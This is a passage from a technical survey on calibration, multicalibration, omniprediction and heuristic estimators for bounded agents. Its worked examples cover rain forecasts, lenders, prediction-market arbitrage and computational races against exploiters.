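Their other case was the *permanent* of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but with every term added, so a matrix of positive numbers has a positive permanent. Linear regression on three simple predictors gave an estimator that was accurate on average with respect to all three, but some of its estimates for positive matrices were negative, contradicting this obvious proof. Christiano and colleagues concluded that formalising unpredictable errors through outside tests was unlikely to succeed, and left open how else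 to do it.

Christiano and colleagues mention an alternative to their heuristic estimator that is closer to outcome indistinguishability. In 2015 and 2016, Barak asked for estimates that would look reasonable to every observer in a large class fixed in advance. A heuristic estimator has to satisfy only the observers it is given, in the form of arguments. This weaker requirement might allow a much wider range of observers. They also contrast their aim with logical induction, which gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. They want a heuristic estimator to change its answer because of what an argument establishes, not because similar arguments have a good record.

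### Testing promises of reward

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to an agent that acts. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward, and then learns the reward of that option only. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

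- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

In their example, one option pays a dollar if a distant binary digit of π is 1, and the other pays a fixed amount that changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed amount and promises exactly that amount. The promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the fixed amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit option and promises 49 cents. If the agent can't predict the digits, this option pays 50 cents on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The same holds for any promise below 50 cents.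 The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least the larger of 50 cents and the fixed amount, in the limit. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn that much. It therefore has to choose the digit option when the fixed amount is below 50 cents and the fixed amount when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the digit option instead paid a dollar when a decimal digit is 7, the threshold would be 10 cents.

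An agent that meets these conditions also avoids Dutch books in the limit. If some option, such as refusing to bet, guarantees a minimum reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. Like logical induction, the theory gives no guarantee for a particular round. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine in practice what odds to accept on an open conjecture.

They deal with self-reference without continuity or random forecasts. Suppose one option pays 50 cents for certain, and the other pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options and chose the better one would contradict itself. If it took the 50 cents, the other option would be worth a dollar, and if it took the other option, that option would be worth nothing. But the agent in their theory only has to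 estimate the reward for the option it takes. It gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the 50 cents.

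## What passing the tests guarantees for decisions

The Dutch-book argument for coherence is that incoherent prices cost the agent money. Multicalibration also protects against losses, but for the people who use the forecasts to make decisions. It guarantees that they do almost as well as they would have done by following any rule in some comparison class.

### One forecast for many users

Different people use the same forecast for different purposes. Suppose again that it rains on four of the five days when the barometer is falling and on two of the five when it is rising. Carrying an umbrella costs a commuter $1 in inconvenience, and being caught in the rain without one costs $3. Moving an event indoors costs an organiser $7, and staying outside costs $10 if it rains. The commuter should carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is above one third, and the organiser should move the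 event indoors when it is above 0.7.

| Rule | Commuter's cost over ten days | Organiser's cost over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | $10 | $70 |
| Never take precautions | $18 | $60 |
| Only when the barometer is falling | $11 | $55 |
| Only when the barometer is rising | $17 | $75 |

Ben forecasts 0.8 on the falling days and 0.4 on the rising days. If both users treat his forecasts as true, the commuter always carries the umbrella and the organiser moves indoors on the falling days, so each follows the best rule in the table. Ann's constant forecast of 0.6 is just as good for the commuter but costs the organiser $60. A yes-or-no forecast designed for the organiser, "rain" when the barometer is falling and "dry" otherwise, would cost the commuter $11.

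Ben's forecasts are an *omnipredictor* for these two users and four rules. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the term in 2022. To define it, let ℓ(y, t) be a user's loss from taking action t when the outcome is y, and let k(q) be the user's best action if the outcome is 1 with probability q. A predictor p is an omnipredictor with tolerance ε if, for every loss function ℓ in some family and every rule c in the comparison class,

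E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε

The forecaster trains p once, without knowing who will use it. The true probabilities p* satisfy this condition for all users and all rules.

### Why passing the tests is enough

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, give a short proof that the right tests guarantee omniprediction. Replace Nature's outcomes y with outcomes ỹ simulated from the predictor. In the simulation, the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rule can beat acting on them:

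E[ℓ(ỹ, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x))]

Now put Nature's outcomes back. If this changes each side by at most ε, the inequality still holds up to an error of 2ε.

To see how much each side changes, let s(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), which is how much more the user loses from action t if the outcome is 1. Putting Nature's outcomes back changes the average loss by

E[s(t) · (y − p(x))]

This is also the average profit of a bettor who buys s(t) tickets in each case. On the left-hand side of the inequality, the action depends only on the forecast, so calibration keeps the change small. On the right-hand side, the action c(x) depends only on the case, so multiaccuracy on a suitable class keeps the change small.

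Ann's forecasts show what goes wrong when forecasts fail a test. She forecasts a 0.6 chance of rain every day. If that were right, moving indoors only on the falling days would cost the organiser $35 for the moves and an average of $30 for rain, or $65 in total. Never moving would cost $60, so the organiser never moves. But moving on the falling days actually costs only $55. The estimate is $10 too high because Ann's forecast is 0.2 too high on each of the five rising days, when the organiser has $10 at stake. A multiaccuracy test on the rising days would detect this error.

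Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor *loss outcome indistinguishable* if, for every loss and rule, the gap between the loss from acting on the forecasts and the loss from following the rule is nearly the same for real outcomes as for simulated ones. This is stronger than omniprediction, which limits only errors that make the forecasts look better than they are.

A similar argument works for forecasts made in sequence. Farina and Perdomo show that the omniprediction error is at most twice the multicalibration error on tests built from the users' losses and the rules. According to *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026), the total excess loss over T days for N bounded losses and M rules grows only as about √(T log(NM)). For a thousand losses, a thousand rules and a million days, this is about 3,700, or less than 0.004 per day.

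### Stronger tests, more users

The standards in this table become stricter from top to bottom.

| Standard | Users who do about as well as the best rule |
|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | None in general |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Anyone with bounded losses, if each rule chooses between two actions; for rules with numerical actions, users with "matching" losses |
| Multicalibration | Also users with other convex losses that change gradually with the action |
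| Swap multicalibration | The same users, even if the rule can change with the forecast |

Multiaccuracy limits the error on the right-hand side of the inequality but not the error on the left, so someone who acts on multiaccurate forecasts may do no better than chance.

Calibration over the whole population limits the error on the left, and the work of Casacuberta and colleagues on global calibration shows what calibration and multiaccuracy each contribute. If the forecasts are calibrated, a user who guesses the more likely outcome makes guesses that have a correlation of E|2p(x) − 1| with the truth, which is large when the forecasts are often far from one half. Calibration alone allows a forecast of one half for everyone. But if some rule in the class has correlation r with the outcomes, multiaccuracy requires it to have the same correlation with the simulated outcomes. That is possible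 only if E|2p(x) − 1| is at least r, so the user's guesses do at least as well as the rule.

This combination, calibrated multiaccuracy, is enough for the commuter and the organiser because each rule in their table chooses between two actions. The amount at stake therefore takes only two values, so multiaccuracy on the rules themselves covers every bounded loss.

When actions are numbers, calibrated multiaccuracy still covers *matching losses*, which have the form g(t) − yt for a convex function g. For example, a stallholder might rent t umbrellas at a total cost of g(t) and hire them all out for a dollar each if it rains. The amount that depends on the rain is proportional to t, so a plain multiaccuracy test on the rule for choosing t is enough. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression also have this form, up to terms that the action doesn't affect.

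Calibrated multiaccuracy is fairly easy to achieve. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm alternates between correcting the forecasts on a group and recalibrating them overall. Each step brings the forecasts closer to p*, so the algorithm soon stops. If the tolerance and the correlations that the weak learner finds are both 0.1, their bound is on the order of 100 calls to the learner, compared with a million for the multicalibration algorithm they consider. Their implementation took fewer than 100 lines of Python. In preliminary experiments with several common losses, it always matched and sometimes beat the best linear predictor trained for each loss.

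Multicalibration extends the guarantee to other convex losses, by a different argument. Take all the cases with forecast v. If a rule's action is uncorrelated with the outcome among these cases, its average action is the same for the positive cases as for the negative ones. Because the loss is convex, taking that average action every time gives an average loss no higher than the rule's. The rule therefore does no better than the best constant action for these cases, which is the one the user already takes.

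This argument fails without convexity. Suppose a ship meets an obstacle half of the time and can steer in any direction t from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), where 0 is straight ahead. The loss is 1 − |t| if there is an obstacle and |t| otherwise. One rule steers hard left for half of the obstacles, hard right for the other half, and straight when the way is clear, so its loss is always 0. Its average direction is straight ahead whether or not there is an obstacle, so a forecast of 0.5 for every case passes the multicalibration test for this rule. But a captain who relies on that forecast loses 0.5 on average, whatever direction they choose. Gopalan and colleagues show that one can cover such losses by separately testing the cases in which a rule's action falls in each small interval. Here, the forecast would fail the test on the cases in which the rule steers straight, because none of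 them has an obstacle.

*Swap multicalibration*, like strict multicalibration, allows a different test at each forecast value. The matching guarantee, *swap omniprediction*, holds even against an opponent who picks a new rule and a new loss function for each forecast value. For example, the opponent might use the barometer when the forecast is 0.4 and the clouds when it is 0.8. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) proved in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* that swap multicalibration and swap omniprediction are equivalent.

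### Users can be safe when bettors are not

Ordinary omniprediction does not imply any of these fairness standards. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) proves that an omnipredictor can even be wrong about the overall average.

In the earlier example of borrowers whose repayment depends on a secret key, a forecast of 0.5 for everyone is an omnipredictor when compared only with rules that cannot predict repayment. If someone with the key raises the forecast to 1 for every borrower who will repay and leaves the others at 0.5, the average forecast becomes 0.75, although only half of the borrowers repay. Still, no user is worse off, because moving a forecast towards the actual outcome never makes the decision worse. For a user with two actions, the move either changes nothing or switches the user to the better action, and Casacuberta and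 colleagues show that this result holds for every loss function.

A bettor could easily exploit these forecasts. Everyone with a forecast of 0.5 defaults, so the bettor wins every time by selling the agent a ticket on each of them at 50 cents. Protecting users against a comparison class is therefore a weaker requirement than protecting the forecaster against bettors.

Loss outcome indistinguishability, by contrast, requires a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. The proof uses a *neutral* action, one whose loss is the same for both outcomes. For squared error, the action 0.5 is neutral because it loses 0.25 either way. The rule "always take the neutral action" therefore has the same loss on real and simulated outcomes. Suppose the comparison class includes this rule. If the gap between its loss and the forecasts' loss is nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes, then the forecasts' loss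 is too, so they pass the calibration test for that loss. Comparing the forecasts with each of the other rules then shows that they also pass the multiaccuracy tests.

Most methods for building omnipredictors go through loss outcome indistinguishability or something stronger, and Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that this may waste effort. Support for their suggestion comes from a result about *single-index models*, which add up a case's features with fixed weights and convert the total into a probability with an increasing function. Gopalan and colleagues proved in 2022 that such models cannot always achieve calibrated multiaccuracy, and inferred that they could not always be omnipredictors for matching losses. But in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026), Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues showed that if the population is fully known and actions are bounded, one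 such model is an exact omnipredictor for matching losses.

### Learning from predictors that only imitate

A single multiaccurate predictor may be useless for decisions, but an algorithm that can produce multiaccurate predictors on demand is useful. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with cases made of n random bits, where the outcome is the last bit and the tests depend only on how many of the bits are 1. A predictor that copies the first bit passes every test, because the order of the bits doesn't affect the tests. But the first bit is independent of the last, so the predictor is wrong half the time and has a squared error of 0.5.

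Averaging the copies of ten different bits reduces the squared error to 0.275, while the best rule based on the number of ones has an error just below 0.25. The predictors agree on everything the tests can detect, and their remaining differences are noise that averaging removes.

The general algorithm keeps a running average of the predictors it has received. In each round, it groups the cases by the current average's value and gets a new predictor that is multiaccurate within each group. After about 1/ε³ rounds, choosing one of the running averages at random for each case gives a swap multicalibrated predictor with tolerance ε. For ε = 0.1, this takes on the order of a thousand rounds, whereas combining this work's method for agnostic learning with an earlier multicalibration algorithm would take on the order of 100 million.

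The algorithm has to change the outcomes between calls, so it needs a method that finds multiaccurate predictors for any outcomes on the given population. This general task is as hard as learning the best rule in the class, up to a polynomial factor.

### Calibration and regret

Omniprediction compares a user's results with those of decision rules that use information about the case. A user might also ask whether a different response to the forecasts themselves would have been better. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, define a user's regret as the most the user could have gained by assigning a different action to each forecast value. They prove that a forecasting method is calibrated in the long run exactly when every user with a bounded utility function has an average regret that shrinks to zero, however the outcomes are chosen.

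The proof shows that a user's regret is a calibration score computed with the user's losses instead of squared error. For any bounded loss, this score is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary calibration score, so calibrated forecasts leave no user with regret. Conversely, forecasts that leave no user with regret are calibrated, because squared error is one possible user's loss.

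This regret is stricter than the usual *swap regret*, which measures only what someone would gain by replacing every use of one action with another. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5. It rains on 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.7 and on 95 percent of the equally common days with a forecast of 0.9. Carrying the umbrella is right on average over both sets of days, so there may be no swap regret. But the person would have done better to leave it at home whenever the forecast was 0.7, and Foster and Hart's definition includes that loss.

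Ann's forecasts leave the organiser with no regret in this sense. She announces 0.6 every day, and the best single response is never to move, which is what the organiser does. The $5 that the barometer could have saved doesn't count, because Ann's forecasts don't reveal the barometer reading. Foster and Hart also consider users who see a second signal. These users have no regret exactly when the forecasts are calibrated for every combination of forecast and second signal, and they can then ignore the second signal without losing anything.

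Accuracy alone doesn't give users this protection. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all outcomes are 1, and a forecaster always announces 0 or 1 and is right 80 percent of the time. The forecaster's squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of one half. A user must bet on one of the outcomes, where a bet on 1 wins 90 cents or loses 10, and a bet on 0 wins 10 cents or loses 90. A user who follows the forecasts earns an average of 30 cents, while one who relies on the constant forecast always bets on 1 and earns an average of 40. If the forecaster had announced 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, the user would have bet on 1 every time and also earned 40 cents.

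Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between −1 and 1, someone who follows the forecasts falls short of the best constant action by at most four times the total calibration error. But calibration isn't necessary for such a guarantee. They also give a random forecaster whose users fall short by only about √T over T days, while no method can guarantee a calibration error that small. Omniprediction is similarly easier than multicalibration, since Noarov and Roth need only about 1/ε² outcomes for it, compared with 1/ε³ for multicalibration.

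### Limits of the guarantee

All these guarantees depend on which decision rules the forecast is compared with. Suppose a lender earns $10 from each borrower who repays and loses $20 on each who defaults. If the forecast is 0.5 for everyone, the lender makes no loans and earns nothing. Someone with the secret key would lend only to the half who repay, and earn $5 per applicant. The forecast is still an omnipredictor relative to small circuits, because no small circuit can identify a noticeably profitable set of borrowers.

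As in outcome indistinguishability, the tolerance ε applies to an average over the whole population, so a small group can still have large losses. Noarov and Roth also cover *panprediction*, which gives a separate guarantee for each group in a chosen class. That guarantee is still an average over the group, whereas the insurance scheme pays each customer the amount the forecast led them to expect. The tolerance also scales with the range of possible losses, so an ε of 0.01 can mean $10,000 per decision for a user whose losses range up to $1 million.

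The basic definition also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes. A bank that charges higher interest to borrowers with a high forecast of default may cause some of the defaults. Gopalan and colleagues mention a later extension of their framework to forecasts that influence outcomes.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that each loss depends on a single outcome. Suppose the organiser plans a two-day festival that fails only if it rains on both days, and the forecast chance of rain is 0.5 for each day. The probability of failure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and passing every test on single days does not narrow that range.

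## Whether a bounded agent needs more than this coherence

The results so far suggest an argument for replacing full coherence with a weaker standard:

1. An agent with limited computing power cannot be fully coherent.
2. Incoherence costs the agent something only if someone or something in its environment can find it and use it.
3. The agent can pass every test up to a given size with a moderate multiple of that size in computation.
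4. The agent should therefore aim at coherence relative to efficient tests.

The strongest form of the argument is about how the agent should use its computing time. If nobody could find a Dutch book within the age of the universe, removing it gains the agent nothing. Using that time for tests that someone could run will uncover errors that lose the agent money. If a new test later exposes another error, the agent can correct it then, and each correction brings its forecasts closer to the truth. Cryptographers reason the same way when they accept a code that an attacker with unlimited time could break.

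### Where full coherence is affordable

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives a general reason why limited agents are incoherent, which is that making probabilities obey the laws of probability takes computation. In 1977, the statistician I. J. Good called time-limited probability estimates "dynamic probabilities". Checking coherence is also NP-complete for arbitrary lists of claims, but many practical lists are short or have a simple structure.

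On Polymarket, a website where people trade tickets on future events, one market might cover whether a football match ends in a win for team A, a win for team B or a draw. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so checking that the three prices add up to a dollar takes two additions. A second market might cover the winning margin. "A wins by at least two goals" implies "A wins", so the prices in the two markets can be inconsistent with each other. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) points out that the number of comparisons in a naive check of two such markets grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes in each market, there are about a million pairs of sets of outcomes to compare.

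Checking coherence is much easier than working out which joint outcomes are possible. Two markets with ten outcomes each have at most 100 joint outcomes, which a linear program can handle instantly. Working out which of these are possible requires understanding the questions, and Saguillo and colleagues used language models for this.

An agent should be exactly coherent on small sets like these, and passing tests on average doesn't ensure that. With an error tolerance of 0.005, two predictors can pass even if they price an event and its opposite at a dollar each in 1 percent of cases. Adding the two prices would reveal the mistake, and moving them to the nearest coherent prices would reduce their squared error whether or not the event happened.

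### Errors that nobody exploits

Prediction markets offer some evidence that incoherence lasts longest where traders can't easily profit from it. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made $40 million from incoherent prices on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) examines which kinds of incoherence traders could profit from.

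Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. A "no" ticket on A and a "no" ticket on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar and a "yes" ticket on C pay the same. Polymarket lets traders swap the two "no" tickets for the dollar and the "yes" ticket immediately, but not the reverse. If the "yes" tickets are too cheap, a trader generally has to buy one on every candidate and wait for the result, which ties up money.

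In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found that traders could not exploit most mispricing through a swap. The mispricing they could exploit this way tended to disappear sooner. In separate data up to the end of 2025, traders made about $1.09 million through swaps and $32,000 by waiting. These totals are far below $40 million partly because they cover a narrower range of trades. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but we would expect this pattern if traders remove the incoherence they can exploit.

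The possible loss also depends on how much the agent is willing to trade. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined 8.59 million states of linked markets on basketball games and found only 290 episodes in which a trader could have locked in a profit. The median return was about 1 percent, and so few tickets were available that only small traders could have benefited.

An agent can make some errors that a whole class of bettors can't exploit. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves that an agent receiving one of two possible signals is safe from exploitation exactly when it underreacts to them. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.5, and a barometer reading should move this to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. An agent that overreacts moves to 0.9 or 0.1 instead. A bettor who can't see the barometer can offer it, for 85 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent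 will buy after the high reading and lose 5 cents on average.

An agent that underreacts, moving to 0.6 or 0.4, is safe from this bettor. It will sell a ticket for 70 cents after the high reading and lose 10 cents on average, but it will also sell at that price after the low reading and gain 50 cents on average. Only a bettor who sees the barometer can limit the offer to high readings.

Underreaction can be expensive even without bettors. The organiser from the earlier example pays $7 to move an event indoors, or $10 if it rains on an outdoor event. After the high reading, staying outside costs $8 on average, so the organiser should move. An organiser who believes the chance of rain is only 0.6 will stay outside and lose an extra dollar on average. Incoherence over time can also lead an agent to collect the wrong data.

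So the claim that only exploitable incoherence harms an agent is too narrow. This weakens the argument's conclusion less than it seems to, because multicalibration tests compare forecasts with outcomes. A forecast of 0.6 for events that happen 80 percent of the time fails them whether or not anyone is betting. The more serious problem is that the agent has to guess who it will face. In the example with encrypted bits, the prices passed every efficient test until a clerk turned up with a list.

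### When the population changes

The tests measure forecast errors on average over one population. Suppose a tenth of a lender's applicants live in one town, and the tests limit that town's contribution to the average error over all applicants to 0.01. The average forecast within the town can be off by 0.1. If the lender later serves only this town, its overall error may be ten times as large as before.

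*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a general version for forecasts of quantiles, and the same calculation works for probabilities. Let h(x) be proportional to how much more common case x becomes. If h is in the test class and the original error is at most α, the error in the new population is at most

α / E[h]

where E is the average over the old population. For the town, h is 1 for residents and 0 for everyone else, so E[h] is 0.1.

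Nobody needs to know in advance which of these changes will happen. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result by Kim and colleagues that multiaccuracy on a suitable class is enough to estimate averages in a population the forecaster has never seen. But the result assumes that the relation between cases and outcomes stays the same.

A recession can break that assumption. Suppose every applicant's chance of repaying falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but their files look the same. A forecast of 0.5 is now 0.2 too high for everyone, and no test on the old population could have revealed this. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) covers such changes by using tests that depend on the outcome as well as the file. Passing them amounts to *invariance*, which means that each forecast can be read the same way in every population considered. If the files contain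 no sign of the recession, no useful forecast can have this property.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured both kinds of change for a system that sorts requests into categories and answers only when it is confident enough. When requests that fit no category rose to 30 percent of the total, 75.3 percent of the system's answers were correct. Adjusting for the exact new mix restored that share to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests.

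A change in the relation between requests and correct answers was harder to handle. When it affected 5 percent of the relation, retuning on fresh data restored precision to 91.3 percent but roughly halved the number of answers. At 10 percent, the retuned system stopped answering. Monitoring was also slow. It detected a 2.5 percent change within 2,000 checks only 11.3 percent of the time. An agent that relies on tests therefore has to keep running them, and it will make some bad forecasts before it notices a change.

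### Choosing the tests

Someone also has to choose the test class. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, take the class as given but show what it can leave out. They group cases so that no model in the class helps much to predict the outcome within a group, then check whether a human expert can do better.

Suppose half of the patients in such a group have a collapsed lung, and a physician correctly diagnoses 70 percent of the group. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone has a squared error of 0.25. Forecasting 0.7 when the physician says yes and 0.3 otherwise lowers the error to 0.21. In an experiment with chest X-rays, humans did not outperform the algorithms on average, but human judgment improved the predictions for a subset of nearly 30 percent of patients.

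An expert may know something that isn't in the recorded data, or may use a rule outside the class of tests. Adding larger circuits to the class can help capture the rule but can't supply the missing information. A bettor who talks to the physician could therefore profit by betting against a predictor that passes every possible test on the X-rays.

The agent also has to decide which errors matter. Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner to be able to refine a probability just enough to make the right decision clear. An efficient-test standard doesn't do this by itself, because a test counts an error about a trivial bet the same as an equally large error about a major decision unless someone weights them differently.

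Finally, the computation needed is known to be moderate only when the tests can't query the agent. The best known upper bound is vastly larger for tests that can, and an agent that quotes prices to anyone who asks may face such tests.

### Two predictors that both pass

Two predictors can pass the same tests and still disagree about individuals. Suppose one model predicts repayment from income, another predicts it from savings, and there are four groups of 250 borrowers:

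| Borrowers | Share who repay | Income model | Savings model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high savings | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| High income, low savings | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Low income, high savings | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Low income, low savings | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are calibrated over the whole population, with the same squared error of 0.21, but their predictions differ by 0.4 on half of the borrowers. If this calibration is the only test, it gives no reason to prefer either model.

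Roth and colleagues use the models' disagreement as a new test. For borrowers with high income and low savings, the income model forecasts 0.7 and the savings model forecasts 0.3. Half of these borrowers repay, so both forecasts are wrong by 0.2. The group makes up a quarter of all borrowers, so changing both forecasts to 0.5 lowers each model's average squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Doing the same for borrowers with low income and high savings removes the remaining disagreement.

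In general, if two models differ by more than ε on a fraction α of cases, one of them must be wrong by more than ε/2 on average over a group that makes up at least half of those cases. Correcting it lowers that model's squared error by at least

(α/2) · (ε/2)² = αε²/8

Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the models differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases. Reaching that point takes on the order of 1/(α³ε²) outcomes that neither model has used, however complicated the models are. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, that is about 200,000 outcomes, compared with about 500 to estimate the average outcome in a single group that makes up 5% of cases.

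The procedure is much faster in practice than the theory guarantees. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of similarly accurate models whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5 percent of cases. It always finished within seven rounds, while the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The disagreement nearly always fell to zero on held-out data, and accuracy generally improved.

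When someone reconciles more than two models, the result can depend on the order. On one dataset, two orders gave final squared errors of 0.155 and 0.146. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) extends the method to large sets of similarly accurate models by correcting one pair at a time.

Two reconciled models can still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine that someone called Kasey is among the last 1 percent on whom the models disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast is more favourable to Kasey, and both are practical because there are so few cases. Small differences can also matter. Forecasts of 0.69 and 0.71 differ by only 0.02, but the organiser would stay outside with one and move indoors with the other. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) therefore extends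 the procedure to make the models agree on actions too.

Two models can also agree and both be wrong. After the corrections in the example, both models still forecast 0.7 for borrowers with high income and high savings, 90 percent of whom repay. Running the original calibration test again would expose this error. But if the outcomes follow a rule that nobody can detect, both models can end up forecasting 0.5 and never be corrected.

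An agent that aims to pass all efficient tests can easily get new tests from a rival's forecasts. Ignoring those forecasts can cost money, because a third party can trade on the difference between them and the agent's own, as at the two rain-ticket counters. Roth and colleagues trace this point to a 1991 paper by Nau and McCardle. They also show that a single dataset can settle challenges from a number of rivals exponential in the dataset's size.

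### When both sides get faster computers

An agent that is safe today may face a more powerful exploiter tomorrow, but the agent may also have more computing power by then. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) study this race in a game where Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner receives a larger payoff, but each player's payoff shrinks with every step of their own computation. On a faster computer, each step reduces the payoff by less.

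Suppose that whenever Alice can write a number with n digits, Bob can run about n³ steps. If some factoring method takes n² steps, Bob wins in every equilibrium once the computers are fast enough. If every method takes at least n⁴ steps on a sizeable share of numbers, Alice wins in at least one equilibrium. When Alice's numbers become ten times as long, Bob can run 1,000 times as many steps, but a method that takes n⁴ steps needs 10,000 times as many.

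The same reasoning applies to a hidden Dutch book. If the agent's and the exploiter's computing power grow at related rates, then as problems get larger, a book that takes exponential time to find becomes less of a threat to the agent, while one that takes n² steps becomes feasible to find. An exploiter can also gain from a better algorithm without new hardware. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, showed that even well-supported beliefs about computational hardness can be wrong.

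If the tests make no queries, the known constructions require the agent's predictor to be larger than the largest test by a fixed ratio for a given tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor needs about 66 times as many gates. The same ratio is enough if both grow a thousandfold, but the guarantee no longer holds if only the tests grow.

Agents that learn over an endless series of decisions need a much smaller advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it must consider, and the factor can grow as slowly as one likes. They also prove that the same amount of time is not enough. If it were, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never test the promise.

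*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) describes a different problem that arises when two players have equal computing power. Each player commits to a repeating pattern of moves, and more computing power means a longer pattern. Suppose one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both patterns have 1,000 moves, either player could win every round by choosing a pattern to suit the opponent's, so no pair of patterns is stable. If one has 1,000 moves and the other 1,001, every move in one pattern meets every move in the other equally often, so neither player can do much better than showing heads about half of the time.

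Li and Deng prove that players whose computing power keeps growing can always reach an equilibrium if their power stays slightly different, but may fail to if it is identical. In their model, players can't learn during the game and must use their full power. If players can choose shorter patterns, the coin game has no equilibrium. We can therefore learn little about real markets from the model, but it does show that matching an opponent's computing power doesn't guarantee safety.

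### Preferences

These standards all concern beliefs, but an agent can also lose money because of its preferences. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays for a cherry, then a banana, then the apple again, and ends up three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No outcome in the example is uncertain, so better probabilities would not help.

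To extend the argument to preferences, one would have to show which patterns of preference an efficient trader can exploit, and what avoiding them would require of the agent. The agent may not need to change its preferences, since it could stop this money pump by refusing to trade for anything it has previously given up.

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory covers choices as well as beliefs, but it represents each reward as a number between 0 and 1. Numbers can't be ranked in a cycle, so the theory assumes that the agent's preferences over rewards are consistent.
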